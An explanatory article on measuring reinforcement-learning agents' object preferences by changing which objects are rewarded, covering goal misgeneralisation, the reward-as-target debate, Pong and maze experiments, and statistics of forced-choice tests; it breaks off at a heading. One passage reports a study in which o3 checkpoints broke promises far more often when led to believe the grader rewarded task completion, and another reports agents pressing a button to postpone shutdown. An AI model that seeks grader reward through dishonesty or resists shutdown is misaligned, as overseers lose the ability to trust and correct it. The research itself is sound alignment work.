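# Measuring Reinforcement Learning Agents' Preferences by Changing Which Objects Are Rewarded

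## Why an agent's preferences cannot be read off its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze. After each action the training algorithm receives a number, the *reward*, and over many attempts it adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The designer decides what earns reward, but the trained agent often does not pursue that same thing in other environments. It can learn to collect reward by a rule that happens to fit the training environment, and in a different environment the same rule can lead it to something else.

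Researchers can study such rules by building several versions of one environment that look the same but reward different objects. They train agents in each version, then place the agents in front of two objects and record where they go. "Preference" here means a pattern of choice, and implies nothing about whether the agent experiences anything.

### How reward trains an agent

An agent's *policy* is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to actions. In the mazes that Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used, the agent observes a colour picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. Training runs in *episodes*, separate attempts that end at success or at a time limit. Brown and Young's agents earn +1 on the step that reaches the goal object and −0.1 on every other step, and an episode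 stops after 200 steps. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. An agent that reaches the goal on its tenth step has a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while an agent that wanders until time runs out has a return of −20. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards, so that early ones count for more.)

Policy-gradient methods change the network's weights, θ, in whatever direction raises the expected return, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, writes as $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G]$, with G the return. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, estimates that direction from the agent's own attempts:

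$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ when it observes $s_t$. The update makes the actions in a high-return episode more probable and those in a negative-return episode less probable. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the update. The maze network's input image does not include the reward, and the trained network runs without it.

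Experiments on preferences often use two refinements of this method. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict returns, and strengthens an action according to how far the outcome exceeded the prediction. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually has a critic too, but it limits how much the policy can gain by moving away from its previous version. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that this limit allows several stable updates on each batch of experience, where A2C makes one.

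### Two rules that earn the same reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent in mazes where the only source of reward was a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. This training could produce a policy that goes to yellow things or one that goes to lines. Both policies would head for the yellow line in a training maze, taking the same steps and earning the same return, so the reward doesn't favour either. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's structure, the training algorithm and chance.

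The two policies behave differently in a maze that contains a red line and a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues' agent usually went to the gem, but nobody could have deduced that from the reward, which was given for reaching yellow lines and had no bearing on red lines or yellow gems.

A *behavioural preference* is a tendency to go to one object rather than another when both are available. The agent above has a behavioural preference for yellow gems over red lines. Brown and Young measure such preferences by counting how often an agent reaches each of two objects first over repeated episodes. Because the training objective does not constrain choices between new pairs of objects, as they point out, these preferences have to be found by testing.

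*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. An agent that goes to the gem has misgeneralised if the designer wanted it to collect lines, but has succeeded if the designer wanted it to collect yellow things. Langosco and colleagues call the designer's goal the intended objective and the goal the agent appears to pursue its behavioural objective. They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, in which the agent bumps into walls or gets stuck and pursues no particular goal.

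Their formal definition turns on the same contrast. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the path if the agent were optimising some reward function R, averaged over the candidate functions with prior weights η. The right-hand sum is its probability if the path came from some policy d that has no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the test is low and, on average, the goal-directed explanation fits the agent's paths better. For example, a system that optimises for yellow things is much more likely to take a short, direct route to the gem than one that moves aimlessly.

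According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new environments, and some proxy must be correlated with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *goal misspecification*, where the goal that the developer supplies is itself a poor proxy for the intended one. A designer who wants the agent to seek lines but rewards it for reaching anything yellow has misspecified the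 goal. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

CoinRun also shows that a single test may not reveal what an agent has learned. An agent that runs to the right-hand end could have learned to move right or to approach the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

A *reward framing* is the designer's specification of which objects and events earn reward or penalty, and how much, in an environment whose appearance stays fixed. Suppose every training maze contains both a yellow line and a red gem. One framing might reward only the line and another only the gem. Agents trained under either framing see images from the same set of mazes, so a consistent difference in what the two groups later choose must come from the reward.

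### Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

The goal "do whatever produces reward" fits the training data perfectly, as do "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that, in general, training does not tend to produce agents with this reward-seeking goal, and the question has been in dispute since.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues against expecting training to produce one. Suppose a person presses a button to deliver reward each time an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens what the network was doing at the time, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The agent has never earned reward by acting on thoughts about the button, so the updates have not strengthened such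 thoughts. Even if the agent later works out what the button does, its training gives it no particular reason to seize the button.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. This rebuts the objection that reward must become an agent's goal because an agent devoted to reward would earn the most, but it leaves open which of the accompanying features an agent will learn to pursue.

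Turner has since narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations preceding it, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient training algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which do not plan with a model of the environment.

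In an online discussion entitled *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, Gwern argued that a model-free algorithm can produce a network that tracks reward on its own. In his example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which is rewarded. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the experimenter swaps which lever is rewarded. A second network has memory, receives a record of its past rewards, and is trained by the same algorithm through many swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen, because it has learned a procedure for finding reward.

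Agents that plan are a harder case for Turner's view, which he sets aside in his note. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches through possible moves and scores positions with a learned *value function*, an estimate of future reward, so another contributor to the discussion described it as optimising a combination of predicted and actual reward. Seth Herd, who has worked on reward learning in the brain, argued there that any agent that picks actions by their estimated future reward, and estimates well, will in effect seek reward. But an agent's estimates can be wrong. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned a proxy based on location. An agent that planned with that critic would head for that location and reach the coin only if the coin was there.

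In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner wrote that he now thinks reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously. The most direct evidence so far comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model, rewards. Some copies learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the others learned the reverse. When a task could be finished only by breaking a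 promise, copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes earns reward. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to another goal. The finding also does not carry over easily to small agents in mazes. Langosco and colleagues' network takes in pixels and keeps no record of past rewards, so it is much more like Gwern's first network than his second. For agents like these, the practical question is which of the visible things that occur alongside reward they have learned to pursue.

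### What a behavioural definition includes and leaves out

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, set the strictest standard for how consistent a choice must be to count as a preference. They say an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X deterministically, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically, that is, with some element of chance. They write that someone who picks X 60% of the time lacks a preference. The same is true of an agent that goes to the yellow gem in nine mazes out of ten, although that agent has a strong preference under the looser definition given earlier.

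The strict definition suits the purpose of Thornley and colleagues, who want agents that will not resist being shut down and plan to train them to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid environment with a button that postponed the end of the run, conventionally trained agents pressed the button with probability close to 1, and agents trained by the new method pressed it with probability close to 0.5. Research on rewarded objects needs a different definition, because a change in reward may move an agent's choices from 55% to 95% in favour of one object, and the strict definition would hide this effect by counting both as "no preference".

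An even split between two options can also have several explanations. Thornley and colleagues distinguish indifference from a *preferential gap*, in which the agent neither prefers one option nor ranks the two as equal. If one option is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will always take it, while an agent with a preferential gap may still choose at random. Their own agents showed the pattern of a preferential gap. They chose randomly between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run, whether the long run's coin was worth 1 or 2, although the two results came from separate agents. A split can also arise between agents instead of within one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found one setting in which about half of the agents pursued each object, which is different from every agent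 choosing at random.

Choosing X over Y is only one of the things people mean by preferring X. Thornley and colleagues list three others: feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, and judging X to be better. A behavioural definition covers none of these. It also doesn't specify what guided the choice, so an agent heading for the gem may be responding to its colour, a detail of its outline, or a feature that no one has thought to vary.

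An experiment on how reward forms preferences therefore needs environment variants, a choice test and a measure of attention. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combined such controlled comparisons in a custom version of Pong. The variants look the same but have different reward functions, so any difference between agents can be traced to the reward. The choice test shows which object an agent goes to when it cannot go to both. Attention here is an estimate of how strongly each object in the picture influences the network's output, which helps narrow down what the agent was responding to. Beylier and colleagues caution that this estimate cannot establish on its own that the policy uses an object, so it has to be read alongside the agent's behavior.

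## Building environments that reward only some objects

### Three versions of Pong

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of a screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other player's paddle. Beylier and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game so that they could add a second ball and decide what each ball was worth. The agent moves one paddle and a simple fixed program moves the other. They trained agents in three versions:

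| Version | Balls present | How ball 1 moves | Reward from ball 1 | How ball 2 moves | Reward from ball 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ball 1 | Bounces off the walls and both paddles | +1 when it gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent | – | – |
| 1 | Both | As in version 0 | As in version 0 | Same as ball 1 | None |
| 2 | Both | As in version 0 | As in version 0 | Bounces off the walls and the agent's paddle, but passes through the opponent's | +1 when the agent hits it, −1 when it gets past the agent |

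In version 1, ball 2 is a *distractor*, an object that the agent can see and touch but that earns no reward. Comparing version 1 with version 0 shows the effect of adding a distractor. Comparing version 1 with version 2 is meant to show the effect of attaching reward to ball 2.

The starting positions make the agent choose between the balls from the beginning of training. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, which the game picks at random, but one goes up and the other goes down. On each frame, a ball moves 4 pixels across and 2 pixels up or down, and a paddle can move 2 pixels. The picture is 84 pixels wide, so the balls take about ten frames to reach the agent's side. By then they are roughly 40 pixels apart, and a paddle that started in the middle can have moved only 20, so the agent can hit only one of them.

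Other rules apply to ball 1 alone. The opponent's paddle always moves to the height of ball 1, wherever ball 2 is. A rally ends when ball 1 gets past either paddle, which Beylier and colleagues call the end of an episode, and both balls then return to the middle. Ball 2 can go out of play without ending the rally.

### What changes besides the reward

The three versions only roughly match Beylier and colleagues' description of them as having "identical visuals but distinct reward functions". Version 0 has one fewer ball, and in version 2 ball 2 passes through the opponent's paddle instead of bouncing off it. If agents trained in version 2 treat ball 2 differently from agents trained in version 1, the cause could be the new reward, the new movement or both, and comparing these three versions cannot show which.

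Versions of a game may also differ in length. *Revealing the learning process in reinforcement learning agents through attention-oriented metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) describes an earlier form of the experiment in which either player won by reaching 21 points, except in version 2, where the agent needed 41. The score appears on the screen, so agents in version 2 saw scores that never appeared in the other versions, and some of them switched between the balls depending on the score.

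Within a single version, the balls also differ in ways besides reward. In version 1, the opponent follows ball 1, so the ball level with the opponent's paddle is usually ball 1. An agent that learned to hit whichever ball the opponent was following would earn about as much as one that recognised ball 1 by its appearance. The opponent also doesn't try to stop ball 2, so ball 2 probably comes back to the agent less often, and the agent gets less practice with it.

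In version 2, the two balls also earn reward at different rates. Ball 1 earns +1 or −1 per rally, however long the rally lasts, while ball 2 earns +1 for every hit. If the agent returns ball 1 four times and then wins the point, it earns +1, or 0.25 per hit, whereas four hits on ball 2 earn +4.

The number of possible hits on ball 2 in a rally depends on what happens to the ball behind the opponent's paddle. If it bounces back from the edge of the screen, the agent can collect +1 on each return for as long as ball 1 stays in play. Winning the point with ball 1 would end these rewards, so the agent could collect more by prolonging the rally than by scoring. If ball 2 stays out of play until the next rally, the agent can collect at most +1 per rally from it, the same maximum as from ball 1.

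Even in that case the first choice of a rally favours ball 2. Take a rally in version 2 that starts towards the agent, and let *p* be the chance that the agent wins the point once it has returned ball 1. If a missed ball 2 stays out of play until the next rally, the agent's expected reward for the rally is:

| Version | Agent hits ball 1 and misses ball 2 | Agent hits ball 2 and misses ball 1 |
|---|---|---|
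| 1 | *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 + (2*p* − 1) = 2*p* − 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Ball 1 is the better choice in version 1 for any agent that ever wins a point, and ball 2 is the better choice in version 2 for any agent that ever loses one. For example, in version 2 an agent that wins 75% of its points can expect −0.5 from going to ball 1 and 0 from going to ball 2. Discounting makes ball 2 even more favorable, because the agent loses a point immediately when it misses ball 2, while the reward for winning with ball 1 comes later.

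So although both balls earn reward in version 2, ball 2 is worth more. As expected, agents trained there tended to choose ball 2, but we can't infer from this how they would choose between two balls that earned the same reward.

The software between the game and the agent can change the rewards again. Beylier and colleagues ran their game through a standard set of conversions for Atari games from the Stable-Baselines3 library. By default, according to the library's *Atari Wrappers* documentation, these repeat each action for four frames and clip the reward from each step to −1, 0 or +1. Under those defaults, an agent in version 2 that missed both balls in the same step would lose 1 point of reward instead of 2, the same as an agent that hit ball 1 and missed ball 2. This matters only if Beylier and colleagues kept the default clipping, but it is a good reason to record the reward that the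 training algorithm receives, along with the events that produced it.

### Colours that the agent can barely see

Beylier and colleagues drew ball 1 in near-white (RGB 236, 236, 236) and ball 2 in yellow (RGB 255, 255, 0). To check whether the colours affected the results, they trained 20 more agents in each version with the colours swapped. Agents in version 1 still gave more attention to ball 1, and agents in version 2 still gave more to ball 2.

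However, the agents never saw white and yellow. The Atari conversions turn every frame into greyscale before the network receives it. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, the documentation of a widely used image-processing library, gives the usual formula for the brightness Y of a pixel:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

OpenRL's *atari wrappers*, a similar set of conversions from another library, use the same OpenCV function. This formula gives the near-white ball a brightness of 236 and the yellow ball a brightness of 0.299 × 255 + 0.587 × 255, or about 226. A person could easily tell the balls apart in the original game, but the network receives two light greys that differ by 10 levels out of 255, or about 4% of the range.

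Exchanging the colours therefore hardly changed the input, so a large change in the results would have been surprising. The agents may still have used the difference in brightness. Computer-drawn frames contain no camera noise, so a gap of 10 levels is the same in every frame and a network could learn to detect it.

The control has another limit, which would remain even if the colours were vivid. The agents with exchanged colours learned the game from scratch. If agents recognise the rewarded ball by its brightness, these agents would have learned the opposite brightness, and their attention would have followed the same pattern as before. The experiment makes it unlikely that a ball attracts attention just because it is slightly brighter, but it does not show how any agent recognises the rewarded ball. To find that out, an experimenter would have to exchange the colours for a trained agent,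 and only during the test. The agent would then switch balls if it relied on brightness, but not if it relied on movement.

Beylier and colleagues cite the colour exchange as evidence that low-level cues did not drive the agents' choices, but the experiment, as their appendix describes it, measured attention rather than choices. It is at least as plausible that the agents told the balls apart by their movement or by the position of the opponent's paddle. The network receives the last four frames together, enough to show where each ball is heading and which one the opponent is following.

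The same greyscale conversion would turn pure green into 150, pure red into 76 and pure blue into 29, and leave black at 0. An experimenter testing whether agents prefer blue or black objects could get a misleading answer, because the network would receive similar values for both and a very different value for green.

### Mazes in which any object can be the goal

Brown and Young kept the colours, so their network receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels with separate red, green and blue channels. The image shows a maze of 8 by 8 cells, and every training episode uses a new maze. To build one, the program makes each cell a wall with probability 0.2, which gives about 13 walls. It discards any maze whose walls seal off an empty cell, so the agent can always reach the goal. It then puts the agent and the goal in random empty cells, which keeps any goal object from being systematically closer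 than another.

The goal is one of 12 objects, each a combination of a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). It stays the same throughout a stage of training, so an agent might see a red cross in every maze for 3 million steps. Whichever object is the goal, the agent gets +1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step, and the object doesn't move. An agent trained on red crosses and one trained on red rings therefore did tasks that differed only in the shape of the goal, which makes comparing them much cleaner than comparing versions 1 and 2 of Pong.

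In the simplest form of the experiment, the goal is the only object in the maze. Changing the goal from a red cross to a blue ring changes both what the agent sees and what earns reward. The agent also doesn't need to distinguish the goal from anything else, since it could collect full reward by going to whatever object was there.

Brown and Young trained more agents with a distractor in the maze, which again had a fixed colour and shape but did not affect reward. With this setup, researchers can change which object is rewarded without changing how the objects look. For example, they can train one agent with a red cross as the goal and a blue ring as the distractor, and another with the roles reversed.

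A distractor can also narrow what the agent learns. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a blue ring, the agent can tell them apart by either colour or shape. If the distractor is a red ring, both objects are the same colour, so the agent has to use shape. The choice of distractor should therefore depend on whether the experimenter wants the agent to be able to use either feature or only one.

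Distractors could be green as well as black, red or blue, so each goal had 15 possible distractors, or none. That makes 192 possible settings for one stage of training and 36,864 for two stages in sequence. Brown and Young trained 298 agents on a selection of these. They left blue goals out of the second stage of the pipelines without distractors because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the input, so they expected the results for blue to mirror those for red.

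Brown and Young also trained each agent from only one random *seed*, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the random events of a training run. Beylier and colleagues instead trained 50 agents with different starting weights in each of only three versions. Brown and Young argue that their many permutations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, such as the effect of having a cross as the goal, but less convincing for a comparison between two particular agents, where the difference could come from the seeds.

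Black goals are at a disadvantage in the maze because the walls are also black. A black goal shares its colour with about a dozen cells that the agent cannot enter, whereas a red goal is the only red thing in a maze without a distractor. Agents trained on black goals mostly generalised by shape. The black walls could easily explain this, so the result doesn't show that networks have a general difficulty with black.

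### Making a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of reward, the experimenter has to change only the reward. Pong needs two more versions for this. In one, ball 2 would pass through the opponent's paddle, as in version 2, but earn no reward. In the other, it would bounce off the opponent's paddle, as in version 1, but earn reward. Together with versions 1 and 2, these would cover every combination of movement and reward, so the experimenter could separate their effects.

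The objects should also take turns in each role. None of the three Pong versions rewards ball 2 alone, so agents have never had a reason to ignore ball 1. Procgen Heist, a maze game that other researchers have used to study agents with several goals, has a similar problem. The online post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* explains that the agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red. An agent that goes to the blue key before the red one could have learned something about either the colour or the order. Shuffling the colours between games would separate the two explanations.

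Swapping roles works only if the reward is separated from everything that accompanies it. When Beylier and colleagues exchanged the colours of the balls, the rewarded ball in version 1 became yellow, but the opponent still followed it and it still ended the rally. An experiment could separate reward from those features by having the opponent follow each ball in half of the rallies and ending every rally after a fixed time.

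Objects should be equally easy to see and reach. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball but not the paddles in some Pong games, even untrained networks gave the ball much more attention, and agents learned the game in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. When the ball moved faster and the paddles did not, agents ended up paying more attention to their own paddle than to the opponent's. These tests used only three agents per setting, but they show that a difference in size or movement can look like an effect of reward. In a maze, objects should therefore have similar areas and contrast, and be placed at random in cells that the agent can reach.

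The experimenter also has to decide what happens when the agent touches a distractor. In version 1 of Pong, hitting ball 2 carries no penalty as long as the agent gets back to ball 1 in time, so training does little to discourage it. In a maze that penalizes each step, if the agent can walk over the distractor and carry on, a visit adds only the penalties for the extra steps. But if touching the distractor ends the episode, it also stops the penalties, which gives the agent a reason to touch it.

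With Brown and Young's payments, an agent that reaches the goal on step *k* has a return of 1 − 0.1(*k* − 1). An agent that ended the episode on a distractor at step *m* would have a return of −0.1*m*. The distractor is the better option when

$$-0.1m > 1 - 0.1(k-1), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k - m > 11.$$

If the distractor were 3 steps away and the goal 15, for example, going to the distractor would give −0.3 and going to the goal −0.4. Brown and Young's agents discount future reward by a factor of 0.95 per step, which lowers the threshold, so going to the distractor would be better whenever the goal was at least 9 steps further away. In a minority of mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, the object meant to be worthless would therefore be the best one to reach. Letting the agent walk over the distractor avoids this.

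Finally, rewarded objects should give reward at the same rate, unless the experimenter wants to study the rate. Objects with equal rewards can still differ in rate if one gives its reward on every contact and another only at the end of a long sequence. The agent also has to encounter the objects equally often. Even then, the reward it collects from each object will depend on the agent's skill, so reporting the total for each object separately helps.

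Pong could meet these conditions if a plain wall replaced the opponent. Both balls would bounce off the wall in the same way, and every rally would last a fixed number of frames. The agent would get +1 for hitting a rewarded ball, −1 for missing it, and 0 for hitting or missing an unrewarded ball. The experimenter could then reward ball 1, ball 2 or both without changing anything else. If both were rewarded and the agent could hit only one, it would get +1 for the hit and −1 for the miss whichever ball it chose, so a difference in reward could not explain why it consistently favored one ball.

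## Turning choices into a measure of preference

In a *forced-choice test*, the experimenter presents a trained agent with two objects and counts how often it goes to each one first, or how often it goes to each when it is allowed only one. The count is easy to obtain, but luck, accidental contact and the agent's general competence all affect it, so the experimenter has to allow for them before treating it as a measure of preference.

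### One hundred choices in Pong

The Dual Ball Discrimination Test is Beylier and colleagues' forced-choice test for Pong. They generated 100 trials by varying the balls' starting positions and velocities. In every trial, both balls reach the agent's side of the screen at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit only one of them. They gave the test to 20 trained agents from each version of the game and recorded how often each agent hit each ball. The agents from version 0, which had trained with a single ball, served as a reference.

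The positions of the balls can make an agent seem to have a preference it doesn't have. For example, an agent that always leaves its paddle in the middle will seem to prefer ball 1 if ball 1 arrives there more often than ball 2. An experimenter can prevent this by running every trial twice and swapping the balls' positions the second time. An agent that responds only to position will then hit each ball equally often.

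An agent can also miss both balls. Beylier and colleagues plotted hits on ball 1 relative to hits on ball 2, which leaves out the misses. An agent with 45 hits on ball 1, 5 on ball 2 and 50 misses would have the same ratio as an agent with 90 hits on ball 1, 10 on ball 2 and no misses, although the second agent plays far better.

Even without misses, 100 trials give only a rough estimate. Suppose an agent chooses ball 1 with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The share of trials in which it chooses ball 1 will vary from one set of trials to the next, with a standard error of

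$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the standard error is 0.05. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points, of the true value. An agent that hits ball 1 in 60 of 100 trials is therefore at the edge of the range expected from an agent with no preference. The margin is narrower for lopsided choices (about 6 points at 90%) and wider for the difference between two agents (about 14 points near 50%). Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

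The formula assumes that each trial's outcome is random and independent of the others. This is reasonable if the agent samples its actions from its policy's probabilities. If it always takes the most probable action, it will make the same 100 choices whenever it faces the same 100 trials. The uncertainty is then about how well those trials represent the others the experimenter could have generated.

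### Why more trials cannot replace more agents

The margin of 10 points applies to a single agent. A claim that rewarding ball 2 makes agents choose it is about a training method, and the same method can produce agents with different preferences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one rat in a maze and a training algorithm with fixed settings to the rat's subspecies. Running one rat through the maze a thousand times shows precisely how that rat behaves, but the rat may be unusual. Agents start with different weights, and they also have different experiences because their early actions affect what they see later.

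These differences can be large enough to reverse a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three training runs with the same reward but different seeds, in which a measure of behavioural dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher who trained only one agent could have confidently reported an effect in either direction. The runs also differed from one another by more than the study's two reward objectives did.

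The number of agents and the number of trials affect the precision of an average in different ways. If $n_a$ agents each complete $n_t$ trials, the variance of their average choice frequency is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trial}}}{n_a\,n_t}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}$ is the variance of true preferences between agents and $\sigma^2_{\text{trial}}$ is the variance from trial to trial within an agent. More trials reduce only the right-hand term, while more agents reduce both.

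For example, suppose 20 agents complete 100 trials each, they choose ball 1 half the time on average, and their true preferences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error on the average is about 9 points either way. Treating the 2,000 trials as independent would give a margin of about 2 points, which is much too narrow. Running 1,000 trials per agent would barely change the 9-point margin, but doubling the number of agents would reduce it to about 6 points.

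Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources of variation in a small grid world with a red ball as the goal and a green key as a distractor. He trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, and tested each saved network repeatedly. Detecting a true difference of 5 points in success rate between the two kinds of agent would take 43 seeds with one round of testing per agent, and 36 with three rounds. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 11 seeds with one round and 9 with three. These numbers are for success rates and would differ for preferences. Similarly, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), a study of simulated movement tasks, found that testing ten agents on more than ten episodes each brought only minor gains. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give guidelines for choosing the number of agents in advance with common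 statistical tests.

Reveron-Fonseca also made good use of a limited number of agents by training both kinds on the same seeds and comparing them in pairs. A study of reward could likewise train one agent under each reward framing from each seed, then subtract one agent's choice frequency from the other's. If the reward had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that ten differences would all have the same sign would then be 2 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.2%, so ten pairs can be enough to detect a consistent effect.

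Sorting agents into those that prefer an object and those that don't loses much of this precision. Reveron-Fonseca tried a similar yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had "acquired" the task by passing a threshold during training. When he replayed the saved networks, the result changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed would take 93 seeds instead of 11. Reporting each agent's choice frequency is better, and would also show any split between agents.

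### Accidental contact

An agent walking to one object may step on another on the way. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happened in 5-by-5 mazes, where touching either object ended the episode. They placed a yellow line, which the agent had learned to seek, in a maze with an object invisible to the agent. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. It could not have been seeking that object, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

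This changes how to read all the frequencies in between. Let *q* be the probability that the agent heads for object A and *a* the probability that it steps on the other object by accident. Assuming that accidents are equally likely in both directions, the agent reaches A first with probability

$$f = q(1-a) + (1-q)a, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{f-a}{1-2a}.$$

With *a* = 0.2, an agent that reaches A first in 65% of episodes is heading for A in 75% of them. An even split stays even. Accidents therefore make preferences look weaker than they are, but do not change which object appears to be preferred.

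An agent that sees object B and walks around it could reach A first more than 80% of the time, so 80% is not a strict upper limit. The figure also applies to only one kind of maze. In a larger maze, an object is less likely to lie on the agent's route, so an experimenter should measure the accident rate again for each new environment.

### Separating preference from ability

An agent that wanders at random will reach each of two randomly placed objects first about half the time. So will a skilled agent that always goes to the nearer one. Their choice frequencies are the same, but the skilled agent gets there much sooner.

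Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore plotted every agent's choice frequency against its mean episode length. Trained agents took 4 steps on average to reach an object and random agents took 96, so an agent that chose evenly and took 5 steps was clearly competent. The mean can be misleading if an agent gets stuck in some mazes. An agent that needs 4 steps in 60% of mazes and reaches the 500-step limit in the rest has a mean of about 200 and a median of 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this, but reporting both the mean and the median would reveal it.

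The problem is more serious when the test differs from training, because an agent can lose its skill in an environment that looks no harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of Atari games to create variations, most of them easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still. Across 17 games, every kind of agent they tested scored lower on the variations than on the originals, although one kind, IMPALA, still averaged above human expert level. They also had 128 people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then try a variation of it, and concluded that people adapt far better than the agents.

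Delfosse and colleagues explain that agents trained on ordinary Pong learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. One of their variations removes this cue by keeping the opponent still while the ball approaches the agent. In a discrimination test, an agent that relied on the opponent could miss both balls, or hit one by luck, only because the opponent moved differently than it did in training. The agent's choices would then look like a weak preference.

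Differences in ability can also look like preferences. Suppose an agent aims for each ball equally often, but succeeds in 95% of its attempts at ball 1 and 60% of its attempts at ball 2. Of the balls it hits, 61% will be ball 1. An experimenter can detect such a difference in ability by first testing the agent with each ball alone, keeping the opponent's behaviour as it was in training.

In mazes, the corresponding warning sign is a *null outcome*, an episode that ends without the agent reaching either object. Brown and Young counted these for every pair of objects, alongside the episodes in which the agent reached each object first. Consider two agents that each complete 100 episodes:

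| | Reached A first | Reached B first | Reached neither | A's share when the agent reached either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 3 | 91 | 67% |

The two agents have the same relative preference, but agent 2's is estimated from only nine episodes, with a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Its 91 null outcomes could mean that it cannot find its way or that neither object attracts it. Testing it in the same mazes with only its original training goal would help to tell these apart, because going straight to that goal would show that it can navigate.

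### From choices to scores

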